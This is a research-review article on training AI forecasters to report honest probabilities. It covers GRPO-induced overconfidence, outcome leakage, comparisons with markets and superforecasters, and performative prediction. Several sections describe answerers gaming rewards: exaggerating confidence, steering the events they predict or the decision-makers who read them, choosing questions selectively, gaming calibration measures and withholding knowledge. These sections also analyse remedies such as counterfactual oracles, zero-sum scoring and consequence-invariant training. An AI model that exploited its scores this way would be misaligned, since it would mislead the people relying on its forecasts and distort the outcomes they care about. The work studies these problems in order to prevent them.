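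The method failed when the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun. Nothing would have led the model to connect this with good poetry, and its labels were no better than guesses. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data, which is consistent with this result.

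People's labels can also be consistent but wrong. Wen and colleagues asked five people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels never contradicted each other, but only 60% were right. Training on the labels the program chose gave 80% accuracy, the same as training on the correct labels.

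## Does reinforcement learning on real events yield honest forecasts?

The outcome of an election or a football game settles a forecast, so no one has to label the answer. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the outcomes of real events as training labels. The model gives a probability without seeing anything published after the forecast date, and receives a proper score once the outcome is known. The score doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, so if the forecast doesn't change the event, this is the cleanest test of whether proper scores produce honest probabilities.

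The drawback is that each event happens only once. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model reports 0.8 on one attempt and 0.9 on another. With the sign of the Brier loss flipped, the rewards are:

| Report | Event happens (80%) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.17 |

The exaggerated report scores better four times out of five. Honesty is better on average only because exaggerating worsens the score by 0.17 when the event doesn't happen and improves it by just 0.03 when it does. A model can learn this from many events, but only if training preserves the sizes of these gains and losses.

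### How dividing by the spread rewards exaggeration

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method, can lose those sizes. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt earns a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

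Dividing by the standard deviation puts the rewards for different questions on the same scale. But all the attempts at a forecasting question share one outcome, so the division also puts the rewards from events that happen on the same scale as those from events that don't. In a group with only the two reports above, the gain of 0.03 and the loss of 0.17 become equal in size. The 0.9 report then gains four times and loses the same amount once, so training favours it.

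Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived the approximate effect for large groups. Let p be the true probability, σ₁ the spread of the group's rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ the spread if it doesn't. The division changes the weights on the two outcomes from p and 1 − p to p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀. Training then favours the report that would be honest if the probability were

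(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

When p = 0.8 and the reports q cluster near 0.8, the reward if the event happens is −(1 − q)², which rises by 2(1 − q) = 0.4 per unit of q. If the event doesn't happen, the reward is −q², which falls by 2q = 1.6 per unit. The rewards therefore vary four times as much when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by that relative variation gives the two outcomes weights of 0.8 and 0.2/4 = 0.05, so the effective target is 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94.

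The target then moves further as the reports approach it. Its odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current reports. If the true probability and the current reports are both 0.8, each has odds of 4 to 1, so the target's odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Once the reports reach 0.94, the target is 64 to 1, or 0.985, and the reports keep rising towards certainty. If the true probability is below one half, the reports move towards zero instead.

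Choosing another proper score doesn't help. For a score built from a convex curve G with curvature G″, the score changes with q at a rate of (1 − q)G″(q) if the event happens and −qG″(q) if it doesn't. The sizes of these rates are in the ratio 1 − q to q for every smooth proper score, so the tilt is the same when reports are tightly clustered.

Removing the division restores the proper target. Subtracting the average only shrinks the expected update slightly and leaves its direction unchanged.

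Bereket and Leskovec tested this with the log score as the reward. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden probability, and trained a very simple model to report a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly change a given pattern of activity in cells. PPO and RLOO, two other training methods, don't divide by the spread.

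| Training method | ECE, simulated questions | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |

On the simulated questions, ordinary GRPO pushed the reported probabilities to 0.99 when the true probability was above 0.5 and to 0.01 when it was below. Accuracy hardly differed between methods.

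### AlphaBet and events with many outcomes

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. The division changes the training target for each outcome to its probability divided by the spread of rewards when it occurs, rescaled so that the targets add up to 1. This doesn't always cause overconfidence. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and rewards vary half as much when the second occurs as when the first or third does. The targets become about 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15, so the second outcome wrongly becomes the favourite.

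In practice, the division made their model too confident. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on the log score. Training with the division raised the model's Brier loss, summed over all the outcomes of a question, from 0.731 to 0.779, while training without it lowered the loss to 0.687. The two trained versions had similar accuracy. In Murphy's decomposition, the harm came mainly from calibration error rather than lower resolution. Training on the Brier score instead gave the same pattern.

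The full system, AlphaBet, also learns to find its own evidence. Its training questions cover 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, all of which resolved after the model's release. On each of several dates before an event resolved, the model searched an archive of news published by that date, read articles, ran calculations and gave a probability for every outcome. All of these forecasts were scored against the actual outcome, so each event supplied about four training examples.

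On 230 later events, training without the division lowered the Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored 0.624 with the same tools. Training on only one date per event gave a loss of 0.668. Using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, perhaps because the model had practised with less evidence.

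Ye and colleagues split the avoidable loss into the part caused by evidence the model didn't find and the part caused by misreporting the probability given what it found. Suppose the articles it found look the same in two equally common situations, but the full archive would support a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. The best forecast from those articles is 0.7, and the missing evidence adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared error. If the model states 0.8, misreporting adds another 0.1² = 0.01.

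The true probabilities are unknown, so Ye and colleagues couldn't measure the two parts directly. Instead, they gave each model the articles found by the trained model and those found by the untrained model, and allowed no further searching. The table shows the Brier losses.

| Model making the forecast | Untrained model's articles | Trained model's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
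| Trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Better articles lowered the loss by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles lowered it by about 0.06. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra also forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles, so the improved search did not help only the trained model. However, AlphaBet's average log score was still 0.40 below the crowd's on the same date, so the crowd typically gave the true outcome about 1.5 times as much probability.

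### Replacing the outcome with a win rate

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to state the probability that the team with the ball would win an American football game. Scoring each forecast against the game's result made calibration worse, for two reasons. First, a single result is a noisy target, and it pulled the model towards whatever had happened. Second, when the model reasoned in writing before forecasting, training on the final probability made that reasoning incoherent.

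They fixed the first problem by replacing each game's result with the share of past games that teams had won from similar situations. If a team has an 80% chance of winning, a single result of 0 or 1 typically differs from that probability by 0.4, while the average over 400 separate games differs by about 0.02. The target is also the same for every attempt, whoever wins, so dividing by the spread would no longer bias the forecasts.

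For the second problem, they either had the model forecast without reasoning or excluded the reasoning from the training updates. A 7-billion-parameter model then matched the betting market's calibration when it forecast without reasoning. But its Brier score was the same as that of a simple table of past results and that of a leading general model without this training, so the method repaired calibration without showing any new forecasting skill. The market's forecasts were still slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game.

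Few events have hundreds of close precedents. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also notes that grouping cases by similarity leaves some noise in the estimated rates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) used prediction-market prices as the target instead. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's forecasts were closer to market prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5's were. This shows that the smaller model had learned to imitate the market, including any errors in the prices.

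Levy chose market prices after an experiment with simulated random outcomes gave unstable results. In one run the model learned almost as well as if it had seen the true probabilities, and in another it learned little. Levy describes GRPO as dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the bias from that step may have added to the noise.

### When the past leaks into a forecast

Events can take months to resolve, so developers often train and test models on past events and ask them to forecast as if from an earlier date. The outcome may then appear in the model's training data or search results.

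*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of leakage. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the paper's questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 52.7% on the questions that opened after its training data ended, although those questions may also have been harder.

Six models averaged 68.8% accuracy when they could search only articles from before the forecast date, and 88.8% when they could search the live web. In a similar set-up that allowed articles from up to a day before the event resolved, accuracy was 74.7%. Much of the live web's advantage therefore probably came from pages that revealed the outcome, though the live web also covers more sources than the article archive.

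Even a small leak matters when scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a test on past events in which an AI system had a Brier loss of 0.108, against 0.111 for expert forecasters. Leaks affected 1.65% of the system's search results. Leaks that revealed the answers to 3% of the questions could account for the whole difference.

Leaks of the outcome are worse during training, because the reward then teaches the model to look for the answer and state it with near certainty. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) blocks prediction-market sites, removes material dated after the forecast, and has another language model check each remaining page for hints of the outcome. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collects and stores the evidence before the event and trains only the forecasting step on it, because a later search could turn up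 the result.

### How do AI forecasts compare with experts and markets?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

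Results are similar on ForecastBench, which also uses events that are still undecided. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024 and answered different questions from the AI forecasts, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustments.

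Market questions are a weaker test of independent judgement than they appear, because most ForecastBench entrants see the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that repeating this price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than the score for copying it.

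Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. But of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt, so it was harder to beat.

*Not So Fast* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its input. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but such a high correlation suggests copying. *Not So Fast* also cites a *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market.

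These rankings can't show how much reinforcement learning contributes, because they compare whole systems. Cassi's, for example, searches for evidence and combines forecasts from several models. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), by Thinking Machines and the forecasting company Mantic, gives more direct evidence. It reports that reinforcement learning on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions significantly improved the forecasts of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. *Do Your Own Research* does more to rule out copying market prices. It hides them during training, so the model can improve its Brier reward only by using its research and what it already knows.

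## Can a scored answerer gain by influencing what it predicts?

The proof that honesty earns the best expected score assumes that the event's probability stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, when he wrote that neither the forecaster nor the client may influence the event. A published forecast that a bank will fail can violate the assumption by making the failure more likely.

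Suppose people react to a published forecast q so that the event happens with probability

f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q.

A forecast q is self-consistent if the event's probability after people react to the forecast, f(q), equals q. Here the only self-consistent forecast is 0.6. The expected Brier loss is the sum of f(q)(1 − f(q)), which measures how unpredictable the event is, and (q − f(q))², which measures how far the forecast is from the event's probability.

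| Report | Event's probability | Unpredictability | Misreporting | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The total is 0.3 − 0.1q, so it is lowest when the answerer reports certainty (q = 1). Compared with reporting 0.6, this adds 0.04 for inaccuracy but removes 0.08 by making the event more predictable.

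*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies relationships of this form and adds a penalty for reports that an auditor finds to be false. If the penalty is k/2 times the squared distance from 0.6, the best report is 0.6 + 0.1/k, capped at 1. With k = 1 the best report is 0.7, and no finite k brings it down to 0.6. Paying the answerer a flat fee and relying on the audit alone would work, but the auditor would then already have to know the right probability.

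A forecast can have several self-consistent values, meaning values that prove right once people have reacted to them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run, where 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the AI scores no better by choosing the forecast that makes a run unlikely. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, a forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely. That forecast has the lowest loss, 0.054.

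There may also be no right answer. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, forecasting a wave of Covid-19 with a probability above 50% leads to social distancing, which prevents the wave. If the forecast is any lower, the wave happens.

### How far does the best report stray?

No strictly proper score avoids the problem. For any such score and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case where that probability is the only self-consistent forecast, yet another report scores higher. Under mild smoothness assumptions, if the link between forecasts and outcomes is chosen at random, the highest-scoring report is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at the edge of the range.

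For yes-or-no questions, the curve G that generates a proper score shows why. The expected score of a report q is G(q) + (f(q) − q)G′(q), whose slope is

f′(q)G′(q) + (f(q) − q)G″(q).

At a self-consistent forecast the second term is zero. The first is also zero only if the forecast has no influence there, or if G is flat, which for the Brier score happens only at 0.5. Otherwise a small lie pays. Setting the slope to zero gives the error in the best report:

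q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q).

For the Brier score, the last fraction is q − 0.5, so the error is at most half the influence f′. In the worked example, this limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.2.

A different score can shrink the error on yes-or-no questions. If G(q) = e^(Kq), the error is at most 1/K times the influence, so with K = 50 and an influence of 0.5 it is at most 0.01. But a small misreport then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2, so training would do almost nothing to make probabilities near 1/2 accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no score can make the error arbitrarily small for a given amount of influence.

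They also calculated the best reports under the Brier score for 948 randomly generated ways a forecast could affect the probabilities of five outcomes. The stated probabilities were on average 0.10 from the probabilities that resulted, measured as a straight-line distance across all five, and a quarter of these errors exceeded 0.138. The average distance from the self-consistent forecast was 0.15. These calculations describe an ideal score-maximiser, not a trained model.

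### Where does the incentive lie?

A causal influence diagram shows the source of the incentive by drawing arrows from causes to effects and marking which nodes are the system's decision and its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proves that a system can gain from a change in some part of the world only if a path of arrows leads from that part to the reward. The system can cause that change only if a path also leads from its answer to that part of the world.

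When a published forecast is scored on what happens next, the forecast can affect the outcome, and the outcome affects the reward. Each remedy removes one of these two effects. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) includes the corresponding diagram for ordinary supervised learning, where the correct answers do not depend on what the system says.

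| Set-up | Does the answer affect the world? | Does the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecast, scored on the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Training on independent past outcomes | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer hidden | No | Yes |

The diagrams show which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, and they are reliable only if their arrows are correct. For example, the last row is wrong if a hidden answer leaks.

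### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The last two rows describe a proposal by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that can act only by answering questions. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

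R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper score and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise. The answer can't affect F when it counts, so the oracle does best by stating the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

That may not be what the reader wants to know. Suppose the event in the worked case has a 40% chance if nobody hears a forecast. The oracle reports 0.4, people read it, and the chance becomes 0.5. A forecast of 0.4 can still be what is needed for a warning, since it shows what will happen if nobody responds, but it is wrong if the reader wanted a forecast of next month's prices.

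The hidden answers also have to be gradable. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the machine hides the answer. People must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world shaped by the second's answer. The automatic grader must also be safe from manipulation.

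Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of harmless answers. This limits how an answer can affect its reader, but self-fulfilling forecasts are still possible.

### Conditional forecasts and competing predictors

Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each possible response. In the Covid-19 example, a forecast of a wave without distancing and no wave with it is correct whatever the authorities decide. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores still do not guarantee honest conditional forecasts, because the forecaster can influence which response people choose.

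*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm. One action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and the decision-maker takes whichever looks better. An honest predictor's expected log score is −0.69. If the predictor falsely claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second, so the false claim is never tested. The predictor's expected score rises to −0.56 because the second action's outcome is easier to predict.

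Hudson's remedy is to score each predictor relative to its rivals:

score of i = S(own forecast, outcome) − average of S(rivals' forecasts, outcome).

A more predictable outcome now raises every predictor's score equally, so it doesn't improve anyone's relative score. Suppose a rival honestly forecasts 50% for the first action, and the decision-maker acts on the most favourable forecast for each action. The decision-maker then takes the first action, and the lying predictor's relative score is −0.22. If both predictors lie, either can gain by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best action and receives honest forecasts for it, and that among scores which treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

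The same comparison works in the original example if readers act on the average of two reports. When one answerer reports 0.6 and the other exaggerates by reporting 1, the event has a 70% chance. The exaggerator's expected loss is 0.30, which is worse than the other answerer's 0.22.

Hudson's proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and it is an open question whether the result holds when they have different information. The options also have to be specific, because a forecast of how much someone will enjoy a restaurant can still affect which dish they order.

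Boeken and colleagues instead propose scoring only an estimate of the squared gap, (q − f)², between the forecast q and the probability f that it brings about. In the worked case, this gap is zero only at q = 0.6. No score based on a single yes-or-no outcome can estimate the gap without bias, because the score's average is linear in f, while the gap is quadratic. Two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ under the same forecast would give an unbiased estimate, since (q − y₁)(q − y₂) averages to (q − f)², but an election happens only once.

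### Training that holds the outcome fixed

The simplest remedy is to never reward the answerer for its influence. Supervised training does this by adjusting the report while treating the recorded outcome as fixed. If an answerer in the worked case starts by reporting 0.9, the event happens 75% of the time. Retraining on those outcomes moves the report to 0.75, and further rounds move it to 0.675, 0.6375 and eventually 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, this kind of retraining and the matching form of gradient descent lead to self-consistent forecasts.

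Reinforcement learning can behave differently even with the same score, because it compares the scores that different reports received. If each report reaches the public before it is scored, reports of 1 score higher than reports of 0.6, and training favours them. Training on archived events avoids this, because the model's reports cannot change them.

Self-consistency doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though. In the bank-run example, retraining from any forecast above 60% ends at 90%, and from any forecast below 60% at 10%. Both final forecasts are honest, but the starting forecast determines how likely the bank is to fail. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however predictions influence them, but also shows that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

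It is also unclear how a model trained on the past will behave once it can affect the future. Everitt and colleagues assume that it keeps answering as if it had no influence. Hudson lists ways this assumption could fail. The model might have learned to search for whichever report has the best expected score, or developers might keep the models that score best in live use. The second could happen without any model scheming. In the worked case, a model that always predicts 1 scores 0.20 in live use, while an honest one scores 0.24 (lower is better).

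### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposed Scientist AI, a question-answering system designed around withholding any reward for influencing what it predicts. It would form causal theories to explain data, use them only to compute the probabilities of answers, and have no persistent goals.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the predictor's objective as a loss that is zero only when its predictions match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial beliefs and a fixed body of data. The data keep "this person claimed X" separate from X, so that the predictor estimates whether claims are true rather than imitating the people who make them. Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the loss, the updates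 and the choice between saved versions must not depend on the effects of using the predictions. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change doesn't lower its training loss.

The design treats publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the predictor can estimate. In the worked case, an ideal predictor says 0.6 when asked for the event's chance if 0.6 is published, and 0.8 when asked about publishing 1. Separate code, called the scaffold, looks for a value q such that

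q = predicted chance of the event, given that q is published.

If several values fit, the scaffold chooses by explicit criteria, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. For the bank, it could pick 10%. If none fits, it can take the closest value. This moves the choice between futures out of the training reward and into code that people can audit, though it doesn't remove the choice.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior itself favours no future over another that the initial beliefs treat as equivalent. For imperfect predictors, they prove that

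chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof is a few lines of algebra. The safety case rests on C and R being small, for which they give arguments but no proof, and neither number can be computed directly in practice.

In one illustration, they suppose that serious harm requires 10,000 separate misjudgements, each with a 1% chance. If the errors are independent, the probability of harm is 10^−20,000. They don't rely on the assumption of independence, which is hard to believe here because a network that misunderstands one kind of harm could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The paper reports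 no trained system and describes sorting claims from facts only as a requirement.

### What have trained networks done?

The experiments on these remedies are small. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network with 128 hidden units to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only the episodes in which nobody saw the forecast. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but stayed high when investors could read the forecasts. For example, the network forecast a profit of 6 for a company that would have earned 6 if nobody had seen the forecast, but the company earned 7.8 after investors read it. The self-consistent forecast, which would have come true even after investors read it, was 10.5.

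Hudson trained networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the training signal flow through each forecast's effect on the decision. Without a remedy, the networks became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy over all the actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum scoring between two differing forecasts from the same network also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it, and did so faster and further than just blocking the signal that had taught it.

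Networks learn to influence outcomes when training rewards it directly, and zero-sum scoring can undo this in a toy setting. Neither experiment used a language model or tested whether the behaviour appears without a reward for it built into training.

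## Are proper scores harder to exploit than accuracy or approval?

Here, an exploit is any behaviour that improves an answerer's score without making its answers more honest or informative, such as steering an event towards a predictable result. Rewards for accuracy and approval have exploits too, so to compare them fairly, we need to know which ones would remain if training worked perfectly and found the policy with the highest reward.

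| Objective | Who supplies the signal | Cheapest exploit | Would a perfect optimiser use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A grader, who marks the answer right or wrong | Guessing instead of saying "I don't know" | Yes, on every question it can't answer |
| Approval | A person, or a model of one, who rates the answer | Confident, persuasive wording | Yes, wherever the wording raises the rating |
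| Correctness plus Brier | A grader, whose mark a formula compares with the stated confidence | Choosing easy questions or persuading the grader | Yes, if it can do either, but it would not misstate its confidence |

The case for proper scores is that they make some exploits score worse than honesty. Under correctness plus Brier, an answerer whose best guess has a 30% chance of being right averages 0.09 if it states 30% confidence and −0.33 if it bluffs at 95%. If the chance is 90%, it averages 0.81 by stating 90%, 0.65 by hedging at 50%, and 0 by hiding the answer behind "I don't know". Correctness alone also penalises hiding the answer, but it rewards bluffing and hedging exactly as much as honest confidence. An approval reward may be higher for bluffing than for honesty.

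That guarantee covers a single report on a given question, when the grading is correct and the reward equals the score. Exploits are possible under other conditions. For instance, the Brier score alone rewards deliberately wrong answers, and scoring each entry or claim separately can reward duplicates and padding.

### Choosing the questions

A forecaster who chooses which questions to answer can improve their average score without forecasting any better. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that someone with an average Brier loss of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. For an average loss of 0.09, that range is 10% to 90%. A perfect forecast of 40% has an expected loss of 0.24, so it would worsen the average.

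Comparing each forecaster with the crowd doesn't fix this. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, answering 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. A forecaster who usually beats it by more can raise their average by skipping the question. Adding up the relative scores instead of averaging them removes that reason to skip, but it rewards copying. Suppose two forecasters say 20% and 60%. A third who knows nothing about the question can copy their average, 40%, and get a Brier loss 0.04 below the average of their two losses, whether or not the event happens.

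In training, the developer usually sets the questions, so a model can raise its average by choosing which ones to answer only if the reward leaves declined questions out of that average. Under correctness plus Brier, a model gains nothing by declining if a declined question counts as 0, because an honest answer never has an expected reward below 0. Selection is still a problem when people compare answerers that each chose their own questions.

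### Prizes for finishing first

Many forecasting contests reward only the top scorers. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance and one who thinks 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she gives herself a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% instead would raise that to 80%, because she would then win if the event happens, even though her expected Brier loss would also rise, from 0.16 to 0.18.

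Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball games by modelling both the games and what his rivals would submit, then searching for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy unless it chooses the winner partly by chance. Their remedy is a lottery. With two forecasters, and scores equal to 1 minus the Brier loss, each wins with probability

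(1 + own score − rival's score)/2.

Under the lottery, the first forecaster in the example expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting 80% and 49.4% by reporting 95%. The lottery favours the better forecaster only slightly, so for independent events the proposal is to run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the best forecaster almost always wins the prize.

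A developer who tests many versions of a model on a few events and keeps the top scorer is running the same kind of contest, and may well pick a version whose probabilities were too extreme but scored well by luck.

### When the reward is not the score itself

Even without rivals, a reward that isn't linear in a proper score can distort reports. Suppose a developer gives a bonus only when the Brier loss is below 0.05. An answerer with a belief of 0.7 never gets the bonus if it reports 0.7, since its loss is either 0.09 or 0.49. If it reports 0.8, it gets the bonus 70% of the time.

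The distortion can be hard to spot. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, but Sempere and Lawsen proved that its full scoring system was improper. In some situations, a forecaster could improve their expected score by entering a much higher probability than they believed.

Mixing approval into the reward can have the same effect. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an AI agent that states its confidence before acting and gains something whenever a person approves the action. Let A be the value of approval and C the weight on the Brier score. If the chance of approval equals the stated confidence q, the part of the expected reward that depends on q is

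A·q − C(q − p)²,

which is highest at q = p + A/(2C). If approval is worth a fifth as much as the weight on the Brier score, the agent overstates its confidence by 10 percentage points.

Now suppose the person approves all answers given with at least 90% confidence and no others. An agent with a belief of 0.8 loses 0.01C by claiming 90%, while one with a belief of 0.6 loses 0.09C. If approval is worth 0.05C, the first agent exaggerates and the second tells the truth. Lovén and colleagues also tested their predictions on three families of open models by generating several responses and keeping whichever earned the most reward. The results supported the predictions. A developer who adds an approval reward to a proper score therefore risks bringing back the exaggeration that the score was meant to remove.

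An answerer who reports more than once can sometimes earn a higher total score by hiding knowledge. Some prediction markets pay forecasters for how much each forecast improves on the previous one. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which an expert gets a hint about some quantity on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public gets one on Monday. Every hint is too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone who has seen both a high hint and a low one can work out the exact answer.

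If the expert reveals Sunday's hint, there is a 25% chance that Tuesday's hint will let the expert announce the answer first. Withholding Sunday's hint raises the chance to 75%. Ban shows that paying less for later forecasts usually makes prompt, honest reporting the best strategy again, but not in this example, because the hints are too closely linked.

### Gaming a calibration measure

A developer who wants calibrated answers might penalise calibration error directly. That is much easier to game than a full proper score. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, describe events that come in blocks of three, with a forecaster who knows the pattern:

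| Event | Outcome | Honest forecast | Gaming forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 or 1 at random | 50% | 50% |
| Second | Always 0 | 0% | 50% if the first was 1, otherwise 0% |
| Third | Always 1 | 100% | 50% if the first was 0, otherwise 100% |

The gaming forecaster says 50% twice in every block, once before a 1 and once before a 0, so its calibration is perfect. The honest forecaster says 50% once per block. Over 300 blocks, the share of those events that come out as 1 will typically differ from one half by about 3 percentage points by chance. Most calibration measures therefore give the gaming forecaster a better score, even though it pretended not to know. The honest forecaster does better on the Brier score, with an average loss of 0.083 compared with 0.167 for the gaming forecaster.

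Apart from proper scores, every existing calibration measure that Haghtalab and colleagues examined gave forecasters a large incentive to misreport. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that a forecaster can lower one of these measures, *U-calibration error*, by pretending to be less certain. Haghtalab and colleagues propose computing smooth calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts. The forecaster then can't tell which past errors need cancelling, and honest forecasts come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error.

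If all the forecasts come before any of the outcomes, nobody can cancel past errors, but a simpler trick works. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that a forecaster who replaces every forecast with their own average never does worse on the standard measures, whatever the outcomes. They then built a measure without this flaw:

1. Pick a random cut-off between 0 and 1 and split the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
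2. On each side, add up the differences between forecast and outcome, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all cut-offs.

Honest forecasts minimise the expected value of a truthful calibration error. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends these measures to questions with more than two possible answers.

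Even a truthful calibration measure rewards knowledge only slightly. Suppose an informed answerer can honestly state 0.9 for half of 1,000 randomly drawn claims and 0.1 for the rest. Its expected error on the new measure is 0.00009, compared with 0.00025 for an answerer that always states 0.5. Both errors shrink towards zero as the number of claims grows, while the Brier losses stay at 0.09 and 0.25.

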